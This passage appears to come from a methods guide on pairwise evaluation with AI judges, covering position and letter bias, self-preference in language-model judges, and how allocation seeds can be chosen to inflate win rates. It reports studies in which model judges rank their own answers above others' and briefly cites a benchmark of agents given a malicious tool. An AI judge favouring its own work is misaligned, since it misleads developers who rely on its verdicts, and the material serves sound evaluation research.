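The shrinkage also makes win rates from different judges hard to compare. If *q* is 65%, X's win rate would be about 61% with a judge that had the lowest flip rate in the summary experiment (24%) and about 57% with one that had the highest (53%). A developer who changed judges between two versions of a system could mistake this difference for a decline in quality.

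Whether 59% is too low depends on the questions where the judge flipped. If the two answers to those questions were equally good, half a win each is fair and 59% is the right result. If X was better on 65% of those questions too, and position bias hid it, the right result is 65%. Closer answers produce more flips, which suggests that many flipped pairs are near ties. But Zarei and colleagues found that flipped pairs of summaries were barely more similar than the others, at 0.876 against 0.868 on a scale of textual similarity with a maximum of 1. Similar text doesn't necessarily mean similar quality, so this doesn't settle the question.

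An evaluator who knows F can reverse the shrinkage by dividing the lead by 1 − F, which turns 9 points back into 15. This recovers *q*, but applying *q* to every question assumes that the flipped questions would have gone the same way as the rest. The evaluator can also account for order in the statistical model. The Bradley-Terry model gives each system a strength that predicts how often it beats the others, and *DIAL* (2026) notes that the model can include a term for display order, an extension that dates from 1977.

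Allowing ties doesn't prevent the pull towards 50% either. If a judge calls a tie where it would otherwise have picked the first slot, X gets half a win for certain instead of a 50% chance of a full win. X's expected win rate is the same, but the result of that comparison no longer depends on the random slot assignment.

### Favouring a slot or favouring a letter

When the first answer is always labelled A, a judge's preference for the letter A looks like a preference for the first position, as it did with Claude-v1 in Zheng and colleagues' renaming test.

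Research on multiple-choice tests has found the same problem. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) attributes models' uneven choices mainly to a preference for particular option letters. Position had a less regular effect that varied with the model and the task. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer through options A to D and found that some models avoided D. D was always last, so the experiment couldn't show whether the letter or the position was responsible. Both studies used exam questions, so neither measures how large the letter effect is when a model compares two long answers.

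To separate the two preferences, an evaluator can vary the slot and the letter independently. This gives four versions of each prompt, including two in which the answer labelled B comes first. Here are invented win rates for X in each version:

| | X has label A | X has label B |
|---|---|---|
| X in the first slot | 75% | 65% |
| X in the second slot | 55% | 45% |

X averages 70% in the first slot and 50% in the second, so the first slot adds 20 points. It averages 65% as A and 55% as B, so the letter A adds 10. The usual design, in which A always comes first, includes only the 75% and the 45%, so the effects of slot and letter can't be separated within the 30-point difference. A judge that favoured the first slot and the letter B equally would even appear unbiased in this design, because the two preferences would cancel out.

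The summary experiment provides some evidence without this design. Summary A came before Summary B in both layouts, but GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 switched from favouring A to favouring B when the article moved from the beginning to the end. A fixed preference for one letter can't explain that change.

New labels may help with a letter preference, while a slot preference calls for a different layout or for judging in both orders.

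### How to check for a side preference

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) describes a layout error that made judges look better than they were. The benchmark tests whether a judge gives the same verdict when someone rewords its instructions. In an early version, the correct answer came first in every pairwise question, and most judges scored a perfect 1.000 for consistency. A judge that ignored the answers and always replied "A" would also have scored 1.000 and been right every time.

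The researchers withdrew that version after reviewers examined it, and rebuilt the benchmark to show every pair in both orders. A judge that always replies "A" would still be consistent under rewording, but would now be right only half the time. Consistency scores therefore need to be reported with accuracy scores, which are useful only if the correct answer changes position.

The simplest way to check an ordinary evaluation for position bias is to count wins by slot. After random assignment, an unbiased judge should give the first slot about 50% of its decided verdicts, however much better one system is, because each system is in the first slot about half the time. In the example with the 40% bias, the first slot would win 70%. The check doesn't work if one system was always first, since its wins would also be wins for that slot.

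A substantial bias can go undetected in a small sample. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports wins by slot for two judges on 29 questions. With GPT-4o-mini, the first answer won 21 times, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven only 2.4% of the time. With GPT-4.1-mini, it won 17 times, or 59%. That is well within the range expected by chance, but the range for 29 questions is about 32% to 68%, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4.1-mini is unbiased. With 400 decided verdicts, the range narrows to about 45% to 55%.

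An even split between the slots doesn't guarantee a low flip rate. When the article came last, GPT-OSS-120b gave the first slot 49.5% of its verdicts but still flipped on 24% of pairs, because its flips towards one slot roughly offset its flips towards the other. An evaluator has to judge at least some questions again with the answers swapped to find the flip rate. A random sample of 200 questions would estimate a flip rate of 40% to within about 7 percentage points.

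Invalid replies can distort the count too. In the rebuilt *JudgeSense*, 25 judges each did two pairwise tasks, and the median share of "A" verdicts was 52% on one task and 50% on the other. The lowest share was 4.5%, for a Claude Sonnet model. Bellibatlu and colleagues attribute this to replies their program couldn't read, which made up 43% of that judge's output on the task, rather than to an extreme preference for B.

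Similar checks work for human judges. In the crystal study, Okabe and colleagues ran three blind evaluations, covering 1,885 pairs in total, to test whether people's preferences could guide a program that generates new crystals. One of the authors judged the pairs without knowing which program had produced which crystal, and a computer randomised left and right. The researchers registered three audits in advance:

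- **Side preference:** the rater's choices were close to evenly split between the sides, with shares of 50.9%, 49.5% and 49.4% for one side in the three evaluations.
- **Drift:** the rater's choices showed no detectable change over the course of each evaluation.
- **Hidden repeats:** the researchers showed some pairs again without telling the rater. All 47 repeats in which the rater picked a winner both times had the same winner.

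These results are good, but they can't rule out small biases. Each side-preference figure is uncertain by about 4 to 5 points in either direction, and a rater who changes about 6% of such verdicts could still produce 47 matching repeats.

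## Does hiding a system's name stop a judge from favouring it?

Hiding a system's name stops only the favouritism that depends on the name. A judge can also favour traits typical of a system's answers, such as a style of phrasing or a habit of citing sources, and these remain when the name is hidden. The risk is greatest when a language model judges its own answers, because the preferences that shape its writing may also shape its judgments.

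Randomly assigning labels evens out position bias but not self-preference, because the judge still favours the same answer whichever label it gets. Suppose systems X and Y are equally good, and the judge is the same model as X. If the judge picks X on 10% of questions regardless of quality, X wins those and half of the other 90%, for a win rate of 55%. Assigning the labels with a new seed will give about 55% again.

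### Telling the judge whose work it is

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues) tested how authorship labels affect language models' ratings. Ten models were given a pool of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as characters and settings, and asked to choose the 20 most useful for a single story. Each model did this 30 times, producing 300 selections. Every sentence came from the shared pool, so a model's phrasing couldn't identify it. The same ten models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities.

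For each judge, the researchers found 40 pairs of selections that it had scored almost equally without labels. One selection in each pair was the judge's own and the other came from a different model. The judge then rated every selection again, one at a time, both as "your own selection" and as the work of "another language model". Half of the labels were therefore false. With three repeats, this gave 4,800 ratings, with these averages:

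| Who made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label "your own" added about 0.4 points regardless of who had made the selection, and all ten judges gave higher scores under it. Compared with their unlabelled ratings, six judges both raised their scores for "own" work and lowered them for "other" work. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their scores for "own" work, while GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for "other" work.

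The two rows are almost identical partly because the researchers matched the pairs on the judge's own scores. Any self-preference in the unlabelled ratings would have affected the matching too, so the table can't show whether judges favour their own work when it is unlabelled.

The unlabelled ratings are better evidence on that point. Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average than other models' selections, and Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points. But nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. Chae and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that estimates how strict each judge is and how good each model's selections are, then measures whether judges score their own selections higher than those estimates would predict.

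At first, the judges showed a self-preference of 0.18 points. But two of them hardly distinguished between selections, giving at least 81% of their ratings on each quality to two neighbouring scores. Without those two, the difference fell to 0.003. When the researchers kept all ten judges and let the strength of self-preference vary between them, the average was still 0.18, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.08 to 0.44. The study therefore found no reliable self-preference across the judges as a group, though the estimates varied so much that some individual judges may well have had one.

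The label effect also appeared when the ten models judged research proposals on a scale from 1 to 10. Calling a proposal the judge's own raised its overall score by about 0.2 but lowered its feasibility score by about 0.1. An evaluator can avoid this effect by removing every mention of authorship from the prompt, including indirect ones such as "your previous draft".

### Favouritism without names

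Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found strong self-preference in ordinary written answers with the names hidden. They used 620 questions that came from practising American physicians and were part of the collection behind Feng and colleagues' physician evaluation. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered every question, and each model then ranked the answers to each question from best to worst. The researchers used a fixed seed to randomise the answer order separately for each judge and question, and told the judges in the prompt not to work out which model had written each answer.

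The main measure, *Answer Rank Bias*, compares the ranks that different judges give to the same answer:

Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the other judges − rank from the author's own model

Rank 1 is best, so a positive Answer Rank Bias means that a model ranks its own answer more favourably than the other judges do. If a model ranks its own answer 2nd and three other judges rank it 3rd, 4th and 5th, the other judges' average is 4 and the bias is 4 − 2 = +2. If all four judges rank the answer 1st, the bias is 0, so a model doesn't look biased just for recognising that it wrote the best answer.

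The average bias was +1.22 places out of a possible seven, and all eight models favoured themselves. The average ranks below follow from the win rates that the study reports:

| Judge | Rank it gave its own answers | Rank the other seven gave them | Answer Rank Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 |
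| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 |

The judges had different amounts of room to favour their own answers, so the last column doesn't rank them by fairness. The other judges already ranked Claude Opus 5's answers about 2nd on average, so its bias could hardly have exceeded 1 place, and it came close to that limit. GPT-5.6 Sol had much more room to move its own answers up.

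Correcting for the order of the answers didn't change the average bias. The scoring criteria didn't explain the bias either, since it was +1.26 on 100 questions for which the judges received no criteria. It was smaller, between +0.53 and +0.62, when the models judged simulated consultations with patients.

Ansari and colleagues then repeated the ranking on 200 of the questions with the author's name on every answer. The average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. Hiding the names therefore did not reduce self-preference in this experiment, and may have slightly increased it.

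### Why the two studies disagree

The most obvious difference is the material. A written medical answer reflects its author's style, usual length, choice of evidence and opinions about treatment, while a selection of story ingredients reflects only its author's choices. Even so, a simple classifier matched selections to the right model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. An answer can therefore contain enough information to identify its author without the judge favouring it.

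Ranking may also bring out more bias than scoring. A judge that scores answers separately can give several of them the same mark, but a ranking forces it to put one above another even when they are close. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compared judging methods on tasks where a program could check whether an answer was right. Self-preference was considerably stronger when judges compared two answers, as in pairwise evaluations, than when they scored one answer or checked it against a list of requirements. The judges saw each pair in both orders, so position bias doesn't explain the difference.

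Raw scores are also a problem because some judges are stricter than others. On a five-point scale, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own medical answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet it ranked those answers above 93.7% of the competition. Its low scores seem to reflect strict marking in general rather than a bias against its own answers.

The two studies also used different labels. Chae and colleagues told the judge outright that a selection was its own, while Ansari and colleagues showed model names. A judge that reads "GPT-5.6 Sol" above an answer may not know that this is its own name, which could explain why revealing names had so little effect.

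### Bias, better answers or uncertainty

A judge that prefers its own answers may be right that they are better. Claude Opus 5 ranked its answers above 99.4% of the others, but the other judges also ranked them best overall. Answer Rank Bias controls for answer quality by holding the answer fixed and changing the judge.

Uncertainty is harder to rule out as a cause of apparent self-preference. Researchers often measure self-preference on questions where the judge's own answer was wrong, since preferring it there can't be justified. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that the judge also finds these questions difficult, so it may be choosing almost at random. As a control, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asked the judge for a new verdict.

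On one set of 58 exam questions, Llama-3.3-70B voted for its own wrong answer over a correct one with an average probability of 65%. It voted for other models' wrong answers with a probability of about 42%, so only the remaining 23 points are specific to its own work. Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to the methods of four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in all. It accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The rest remained significant, most consistently among the larger Qwen 2.5 models.

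Uncertainty might also explain some of the medical rankings. A judge that ranks eight answers partly at random will move all of them towards the middle of the list, 4.5, which raises weak answers and lowers strong ones. This might be why Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers 6.7 when the others ranked them 7.0. It can't explain GPT-5.6 Terra, whose answers the other judges ranked 3.7. Uncertainty would have pushed them down towards 4.5, but Terra ranked them 1.4.

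Terra may still have been right and the other judges wrong. Ansari and colleagues had not completed a blinded review by physicians when they published, so they had no medical standard to check the judges against. A model that correctly prefers an unfashionable treatment will recommend it when writing and favour answers that recommend it when judging, so its Answer Rank Bias will be positive.

Some judges favour other models' answers over their own. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other models had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer both times in 74% of pairs. When neither answer was its own, it chose a preselected one both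 times in 43% of pairs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the corresponding figures were 19% and 42%. Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed little preference.

These results depend on the two scoring models having correctly identified answers of equal quality. If they underrated LongCat's answers, for example, LongCat would look biased for preferring them. But the results vary widely enough that an evaluator shouldn't assume that a judge favours itself, or assume the size of any bias.

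### What gives the author away

Human judges can recognise a system's habits too. In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues left the style of the work unaltered. They noticed that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

Leaving the style alone is reasonable for this benchmark, because a client who pays for a report also cares how it reads and looks. Before the researchers improved the prompt, more than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. A grader could learn to recognise GPT-5 from these squares, but removing them would hide a real defect and let GPT-5 win comparisons it deserved to lose.

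Background information can also undermine anonymity. In *Everything but the Software*, the anonymous packets showed which checks a program had passed at earlier stages, and this history could have influenced the judge's rating of the program's final state. The judge, gpt-6-luna, also came from the same family as one of the models that wrote the programs.

Whether an evaluator can safely remove a clue depends on what the evaluation is meant to judge:

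| Clue | Can the evaluator remove it? |
|---|---|
| File name, run ID or author field in a document | Yes. A new random code for each question is best, because a fixed code lets the judge form an opinion of one system over time. |
| A system naming itself in the text | Usually, by substituting a neutral phrase and recording the edit. The name should stay if the question was about the system's identity. |
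| Font, colours or page template | Yes, if only the content is under evaluation and both answers get the same treatment. |
| Headings, bullet points or dashes | Sometimes, but removing them can make a well-organised answer worse. |
| Phrasing, length, choice of evidence or opinions | No, because these are part of the answer. |

Run IDs can reveal which system produced a response, and they are easy to overlook. An ID such as "sonnet5-run03" contains the system's name, and even a plain number can identify the system if one system's runs are numbered 1 to 200 and the other's 201 to 400.

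Rewriting the answers disguises their source more than removing clues does, but it has limits. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had five models judge answers to reading-comprehension questions with known correct answers. Replacing two words of the judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognise it, and less likely to prefer it when it was wrong. In a check of 500 examples, people considered the altered answers as good as the originals.

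The researchers then tried to remove all difference in style by having the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, but self-preference went back up. Once both answers were in the judge's style, it apparently chose the one whose conclusion it rated as correct, which was usually its own. Rewriting can't remove that preference without changing the content of the answers.

### Asking the judge to guess

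To test the blinding, an evaluator can ask judges to guess which of two systems wrote each answer, much as the clinicians in *MedCaseAgent* did. With 200 guesses the test is fairly sensitive, because a judge who can't tell the systems apart will usually get between 43% and 57% right. The evaluator should ask for the guess after the verdict, so that the question doesn't start the judge thinking about authorship. With a language model, the evaluator can ask in a separate prompt.

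The test should use the actual judge, since a model may be able to tell answers apart when the staff preparing the evaluation can't. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), people and a language model read the title and abstract of a scientific paper and chose its author from five plausible candidates. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024, was right 42% of the time and the people 11%, while random choice would give 20%.

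Correct guesses don't prove that recognition caused the favouritism. Mahbub and Feng asked judges to identify their own answers and found that, when a judge's own answer was wrong, the judge was much more likely to prefer it after identifying it as its own (a correlation of 0.63). Recognition may lead to preference, as the synonym experiment suggests, but a judge may also conclude that it wrote an answer because it thinks the answer is correct. People can likewise attribute every good answer to the system they think is best. Asking judges what gave the answer away helps to separate these cases, since citing its em dashes rather than its quality points to a leak.

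Even if a judge can identify which system wrote an answer no better than chance, it can still be biased towards answers that match its own tastes and opinions.

### Choosing different judges

Since self-preference depends on who is judging, the most direct remedy is a judge unrelated to either system. A different model from the same company is probably not different enough. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked the two answers from their own family an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. That figure includes each model judging itself, but combining it with the earlier figure of 1.22, which counts the sibling model among the other judges, gives a rough estimate for each kind of favouritism. Compared with judges from other families, a model ranked its own answers about 1.4 places higher and its sibling's about 1.2 places higher.

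For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader from GPT-5. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, not far below the 71% rate at which the experts agreed with each other. But it agreed with them less on work by capable OpenAI models, which the researchers link to self-preference. They still recommend human experts as the main graders.

Another option is to use a panel of models from several families. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote among judges from five families and found less self-preference than the individual judges had shown, though some remained. One biased vote out of five matters only when the other four are evenly split, so the panel reduces the bias without removing it. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points more than the panel did, which could easily change the order of two leading models.

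A panel with one judge from each competitor's family can still be biased, because the judges' biases may not cancel out. GPT-5.6 Sol favoured itself by nearly three places and Qwen 3.8 27B by a third of a place, so a panel of those two would still favour Sol. Leaving both competitors' families off the panel and publishing each judge's results separately is safer. Even then, judges from different companies may have been trained on similar data or on one another's outputs.

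Better prompts have helped less. Yang and colleagues had the most biased judges choose a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the winner on most criteria as the verdict. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. In experiments by Roytburg and colleagues, asking judges to reason step by step gave inconsistent results and made Qwen models favour themselves more.

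## How much can the choice of seed change the result?

Changing only the allocation seed typically moves a win rate by 2 to 4 points when there are 100 questions, and by about 1 point when there are 1,000. Random assignment favours neither system on average, but each seed produces one allocation, which may give one system the judge's preferred slot more often than the other. An evaluator who tries many seeds and reports the best result can raise a system's win rate by much more.

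### The spread across seeds

Take ten questions with fixed answers, and a judge that never calls a tie and always gives the same verdict on the same prompt. X wins four questions in either order and Y wins two. On the other four, swapping the answers changes the winner, so the flip rate is 40%. X gets its four certain wins under every seed. Each of the four flipping questions is a coin toss, because X has an even chance of landing in the slot that wins there. X's win rate therefore varies like this:

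| X's win rate | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of seeds | 1/16 | 4/16 | 6/16 | 4/16 | 1/16 |

With *n* questions and a flip rate of F, *n*F questions are coin tosses. The number of heads in *n*F tosses has a standard deviation of ½√(*n*F), and dividing by *n* turns wins into a win rate:

standard deviation across seeds = ½√(*n*F) ÷ *n* = ½√(F/*n*)

About two-thirds of seeds give a result within one standard deviation of the average, and about 95% within two. The direction of the judge's bias doesn't affect this spread or the average.

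The table below gives the values, in percentage points, for the lowest and highest flip rates in Zarei and colleagues' summary experiment. The last column is the usual standard error of a win rate near 50%, √(0.25/*n*).

| Questions | F = 24% | F = 53% | Usual standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 400 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

The standard error of 5 points includes the uncertainty from the random allocation, although people usually attribute it only to having sampled just 100 questions. It reflects how much the verdicts vary, and they vary with both the questions and the order. Variances add, so at F = 53% the total of 25 (5 squared) splits into about 13 from the allocation and 12 from the questions. An evaluator who draws one seed, uses it, and reports the usual standard error has therefore already allowed for the seed.

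The seed can still decide which system wins the evaluation. Suppose X wins 27 of 100 questions in either order, Y wins 20 in either order, and the winner of the other 53 depends on the order. X wins 53.5% of the questions on average across seeds, but about one seed in seven gives Y more wins than X.

When ties are allowed, F + T/4 replaces F in the formula, where T is the share of questions that switch between a win and a tie. Such a switch moves the score half as much as a flip, so it adds a quarter as much variance. For GPT-5-mini in the summary experiment, allowing ties increased order disagreement but would reduce the spread over 100 questions from 2.6 points to 2.2, because there were fewer full flips.

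Swapping the order in exactly half of the questions, rather than tossing a coin for each, also reduces the spread if the judge mostly favours one slot. With the article first, nearly all of DeepSeek-V3.1's flips favoured the first slot, so an exact half split would cut the spread over 100 questions from 3.6 points to 2.6.

Real judges are less consistent than the formula assumes, which adds variation on top of the seed's effect. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), one judge gave mixed verdicts on about 21% of questions when researchers repeated the same prompts at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness.

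### What experiments have measured

No published study seems to have varied only the allocation seed in a pairwise evaluation and reported how far the win rate moved. AlpacaEval's documentation includes a related figure. Its GPT-4 judge gave four verdicts on each of about 650 instructions, with the two outputs in a new random order each time, and a single verdict disagreed with the majority of the other three 14.6% of the time. If order were the only cause, the verdict would change with the order on about 29% of instructions, because a single verdict on those instructions would disagree half the time. But the judge's own randomness could also have caused some of the disagreement, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of order.

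In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026), three judges accepted or rejected the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders, rather than comparing them in pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance.

The closest evidence on a seed that controls only order comes from security testing. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) used a benchmark of 400 tasks in which an AI agent has access to a malicious tool. Python's hash seed happened to determine the order in which the agent saw its tools. Two runs with the same seed gave identical verdicts for all seven models. A new seed changed up to 17% of a model's verdicts, but the share of successful attacks moved by at most 5 percentage points because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. Shifts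 of that size still matter when measuring small effects. One defence appeared to reduce the share of successful attacks by 4.5 points with one seed and 1.8 with another.

A fixed ordering rule had a larger effect than the seed. Sorting the tool list rather than reverse-sorting it raised the attack success rate by up to 19 points, because the benchmark's naming convention put malicious tools first. Always showing X first in a pairwise evaluation carries the same kind of risk.

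Measuring the effect of the allocation seed would take little compute. Anyone who has a deterministic judge's verdicts in both orders can calculate the win rate under any seed without calling the judge again. Unfortunately, they can just as easily search for a seed that favors the system they prefer.

### Choosing a seed after seeing the results

Across many repetitions, the best of 20 random seeds lies on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The table gives the average gain in percentage points from reporting only the best seed:

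| Seeds tried | Standard deviations gained | F = 24%, 100 questions | F = 53%, 100 questions | F = 53%, 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.8 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 2.1 |

A gain of 6.8 points is close to the median claimed gain of about 7 points that *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) found in 53 win-rate comparisons from published papers. That similarity doesn't suggest that anyone picked a seed to improve their result. On a benchmark with 1,000 questions, picking a seed would add much less.

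The usual significance test gives little protection against seed selection, because it assumes that nobody selected the seed. Suppose two systems are equally good, and the evaluator will call X better if it wins at least 60 of 100 questions. With one random seed, X reaches 60 wins about 3% of the time. If the evaluator tries 20 seeds and keeps the one most favorable to X, this rises to about 24%, given a flip rate of 53%. An evaluator who already has verdicts in both orders could search a million seeds and expect to find one that adds about 17 points to X's win rate.

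*Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) calls picking a seed for its result "seed hacking", by analogy with p-hacking, or trying analyses until one gives a significant result. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured the effect of choosing training seeds on nearly 2,000 datasets. For random forests, a type of classifier with randomness in its training, reporting the best of five seeds instead of the average added 0.012 to a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Reporting the best of 100 added 0.026, or 2.2 times as much, which is almost exactly the ratio expected if scores follow a bell curve. Logistic regression, which was trained without randomness, gained nothing.

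An evaluator can select a favorable seed without meaning to. They may rerun a comparison after fixing a bug, change the seed along the way, and stop looking for bugs once the result seems sensible. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) scanned 10,000 training seeds for an image classifier and found a gap of nearly 2 points between the best and worst. It suggests that such implicit selection has inflated many results.

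### Why 42 is no better than 43

Programmers often use 42 as a seed. *JP-TL-Bench* (Lin and Lensenmayer, 2026) compares a new translation model with 20 others on 70 Japanese or English passages. Its program uses seed 42 to draw the A and B labels once for each of the 1,400 pairs, and the judge sees each pair in only one order. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) also uses 42, for a benchmark of answer pairs in which the better answer is already known. The standard loading program put the better answer first every time, which made the study's measure of agreement zero for every judge. Randomising the positions fixed the problem, and a different seed would have worked as well.

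A good generator scrambles its seed, so seeds 42 and 43 produce unrelated allocations. Which allocation favours X more depends on which questions flip, which the seed doesn't affect, so a seed that favours X on one set of questions may favour Y on another.

Developers can have a legitimate reason to choose among training seeds, because different seeds produce different models. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) considers it safe to train a model from several seeds and keep the one that does best on validation data, even though there is no intuitive reason why one seed should beat another. Choosing an allocation seed, by contrast, changes the score without changing either system.

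Fixing the seed at 42 lets Lin and Lensenmayer's program reproduce its 1,400 labels exactly, but those labels may still favor one system by chance. Judging each pair in only one order doesn't reveal the flip rate. If that rate were between 24% and 53%, the overall win rate would vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1 percentage point. For the 15 easy English-to-Japanese passages, which make 300 pairs, the standard deviation would be 1.4 to 2.1 points. Repeating the test with seed 42 can't show this variation. Bounite and Iklassov make the same point about fixing Python's hash seed, which makes runs identical but hides the seed's influence.

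A familiar seed such as 42 is only weak evidence that the evaluator didn't search for a favorable result. It looks less suspicious than 8,317, which could have been chosen after trying many seeds, but 0, 1, 123 and 2026 look just as innocent. An evaluator can also keep 42 and change the allocation some other way. For example, if the program hashes the seed with each question's ID, changing the separator between them from a vertical bar to a hyphen redraws every label.

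### Committing to a seed

Several safeguards can make the choice of seed more credible, but they answer different doubts:

| Safeguard | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the seed before any judging | The results did not influence the choice | Outsiders must trust the evaluator unless there is a dated public record |
| Publish a hash of the seed | The seed revealed later is the one fixed on that date | The evaluator may have tested seeds before that date |
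| Use a public random source named in advance | The evaluator could not choose the seed | Anyone can work out the labels once the number appears |
| Report several seeds | Roughly how much the result moves | The evaluator may have left out some seeds |
| Calculate the spread from the flip rate | How much the result would vary across all seeds | Whether the evaluator selected the seed |

Preregistration can supply the dated record, and *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) used it for its comparison of judges. The record needs to cover the seed, the allocation program and the list of question IDs, since changing any of them changes the labels.

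Publishing a hash of a seed lets an evaluator commit to the seed without revealing it. After the judging, the evaluator releases the seed, and anyone can hash it and check that the two hashes match. The seed has to be long and random. If it is 42, a reader can find it almost immediately by hashing every number up to a million. The evaluator must also publish only one hash for each evaluation, because someone who published 20 could later reveal whichever seed gave the best result.

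Reporting results from several seeds is useful but can take many judge calls. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026), a study of video models, reran its main shuffled tests with three seeds and treated differences below two standard deviations as noise. Three results give only a crude estimate of the standard deviation, whose true value could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured one. *The Coin Flip Judge?* recommends reporting the number of trials with randomised positions so readers can judge how reliable such an estimate is.

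Averaging over seeds also makes small differences easier to detect. Bounite and Iklassov simulated a defence that reduced successful attacks by 3 points. A test that averaged six random orders for each version detected the effect in all 2,000 simulations, while a test on single runs detected it in only 29.5% for the model most sensitive to order. In a pairwise evaluation, each new seed swaps the order of the answers on about half of the questions, so five seeds present about 94% of the questions in both orders.

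### Keeping the seed secret until the answers are final

Publishing the seed early would show that the evaluator didn't choose it afterwards, but it would also reveal which system each label refers to. Clinical trials avoid a similar problem through allocation concealment, keeping upcoming assignments from the staff who enrol patients. A doctor who knows that the next patient will get the placebo might delay enrolling someone who is very ill. Many trials have used sealed envelopes for the assignments, and some researchers have held the envelopes up to a light to read them. Blinding is separate and begins only after assignment.

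In an AI evaluation, a developer who knows the labels and that the judge favours the first slot could, before the answers are final, regenerate X's answers only where X comes second, or find reasons to drop those questions. Random assignment can't correct for changes that someone makes in response to the assignment. Human judges could also use a published seed to identify the systems. A language model that sees only the prompt could not, so with such a judge, freezing the answers matters more than keeping the seed secret.

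An evaluator can protect the labels and still prove that nobody chose the seed:

1. Freeze the questions, the answers, the judge's prompt and the allocation program, and publish a checksum of each.
2. Choose a long secret number and publish its hash. At the same time, name a public random number that will appear later, such as the output of a randomness beacon (a service that publishes new random numbers on a schedule).
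3. When the public number appears, hash it together with the secret number to produce the allocation seed.
4. Run the judging, with the key and the secret number out of the judge's reach.
5. Publish the secret number, the key and all the verdicts.

The evaluator can't control the seed because the public number is still unknown when the secret one is fixed, and outsiders can't calculate the labels without the secret number. Bounite and Iklassov recommend either a beacon or a published hash for their random orders, and combining them gives the advantages of both. The evaluator could still abandon an evaluation with a disappointing result and start another, but the first announcement would remain on record. For a routine internal test, freezing the answers and writing down the seed before judging is usually enough.

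### Results that depend on other seeds

A generation seed can have a much larger effect than an allocation seed because it changes the answers themselves. In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested four sizes of a DeepSeek reasoning model with 16 fixed generation seeds. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored between 41.7% and 65.0%, depending on the seed. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 science questions, it scored between 51.0% and 58.6%.

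Seed 7716 gave the 7-billion-parameter model its best AIME24 score but gave the 14-billion-parameter model its second-worst. Depending on the seed, the larger model scored as low as 58.1%, well below the smaller model's best result. Zhu and colleagues ran each problem 16 times per seed, but the smaller model's score stopped changing after one or two runs, so the repetitions did little to average out the effect of the seed. They recommend using new seeds for each run and reporting confidence intervals instead of the highest score.

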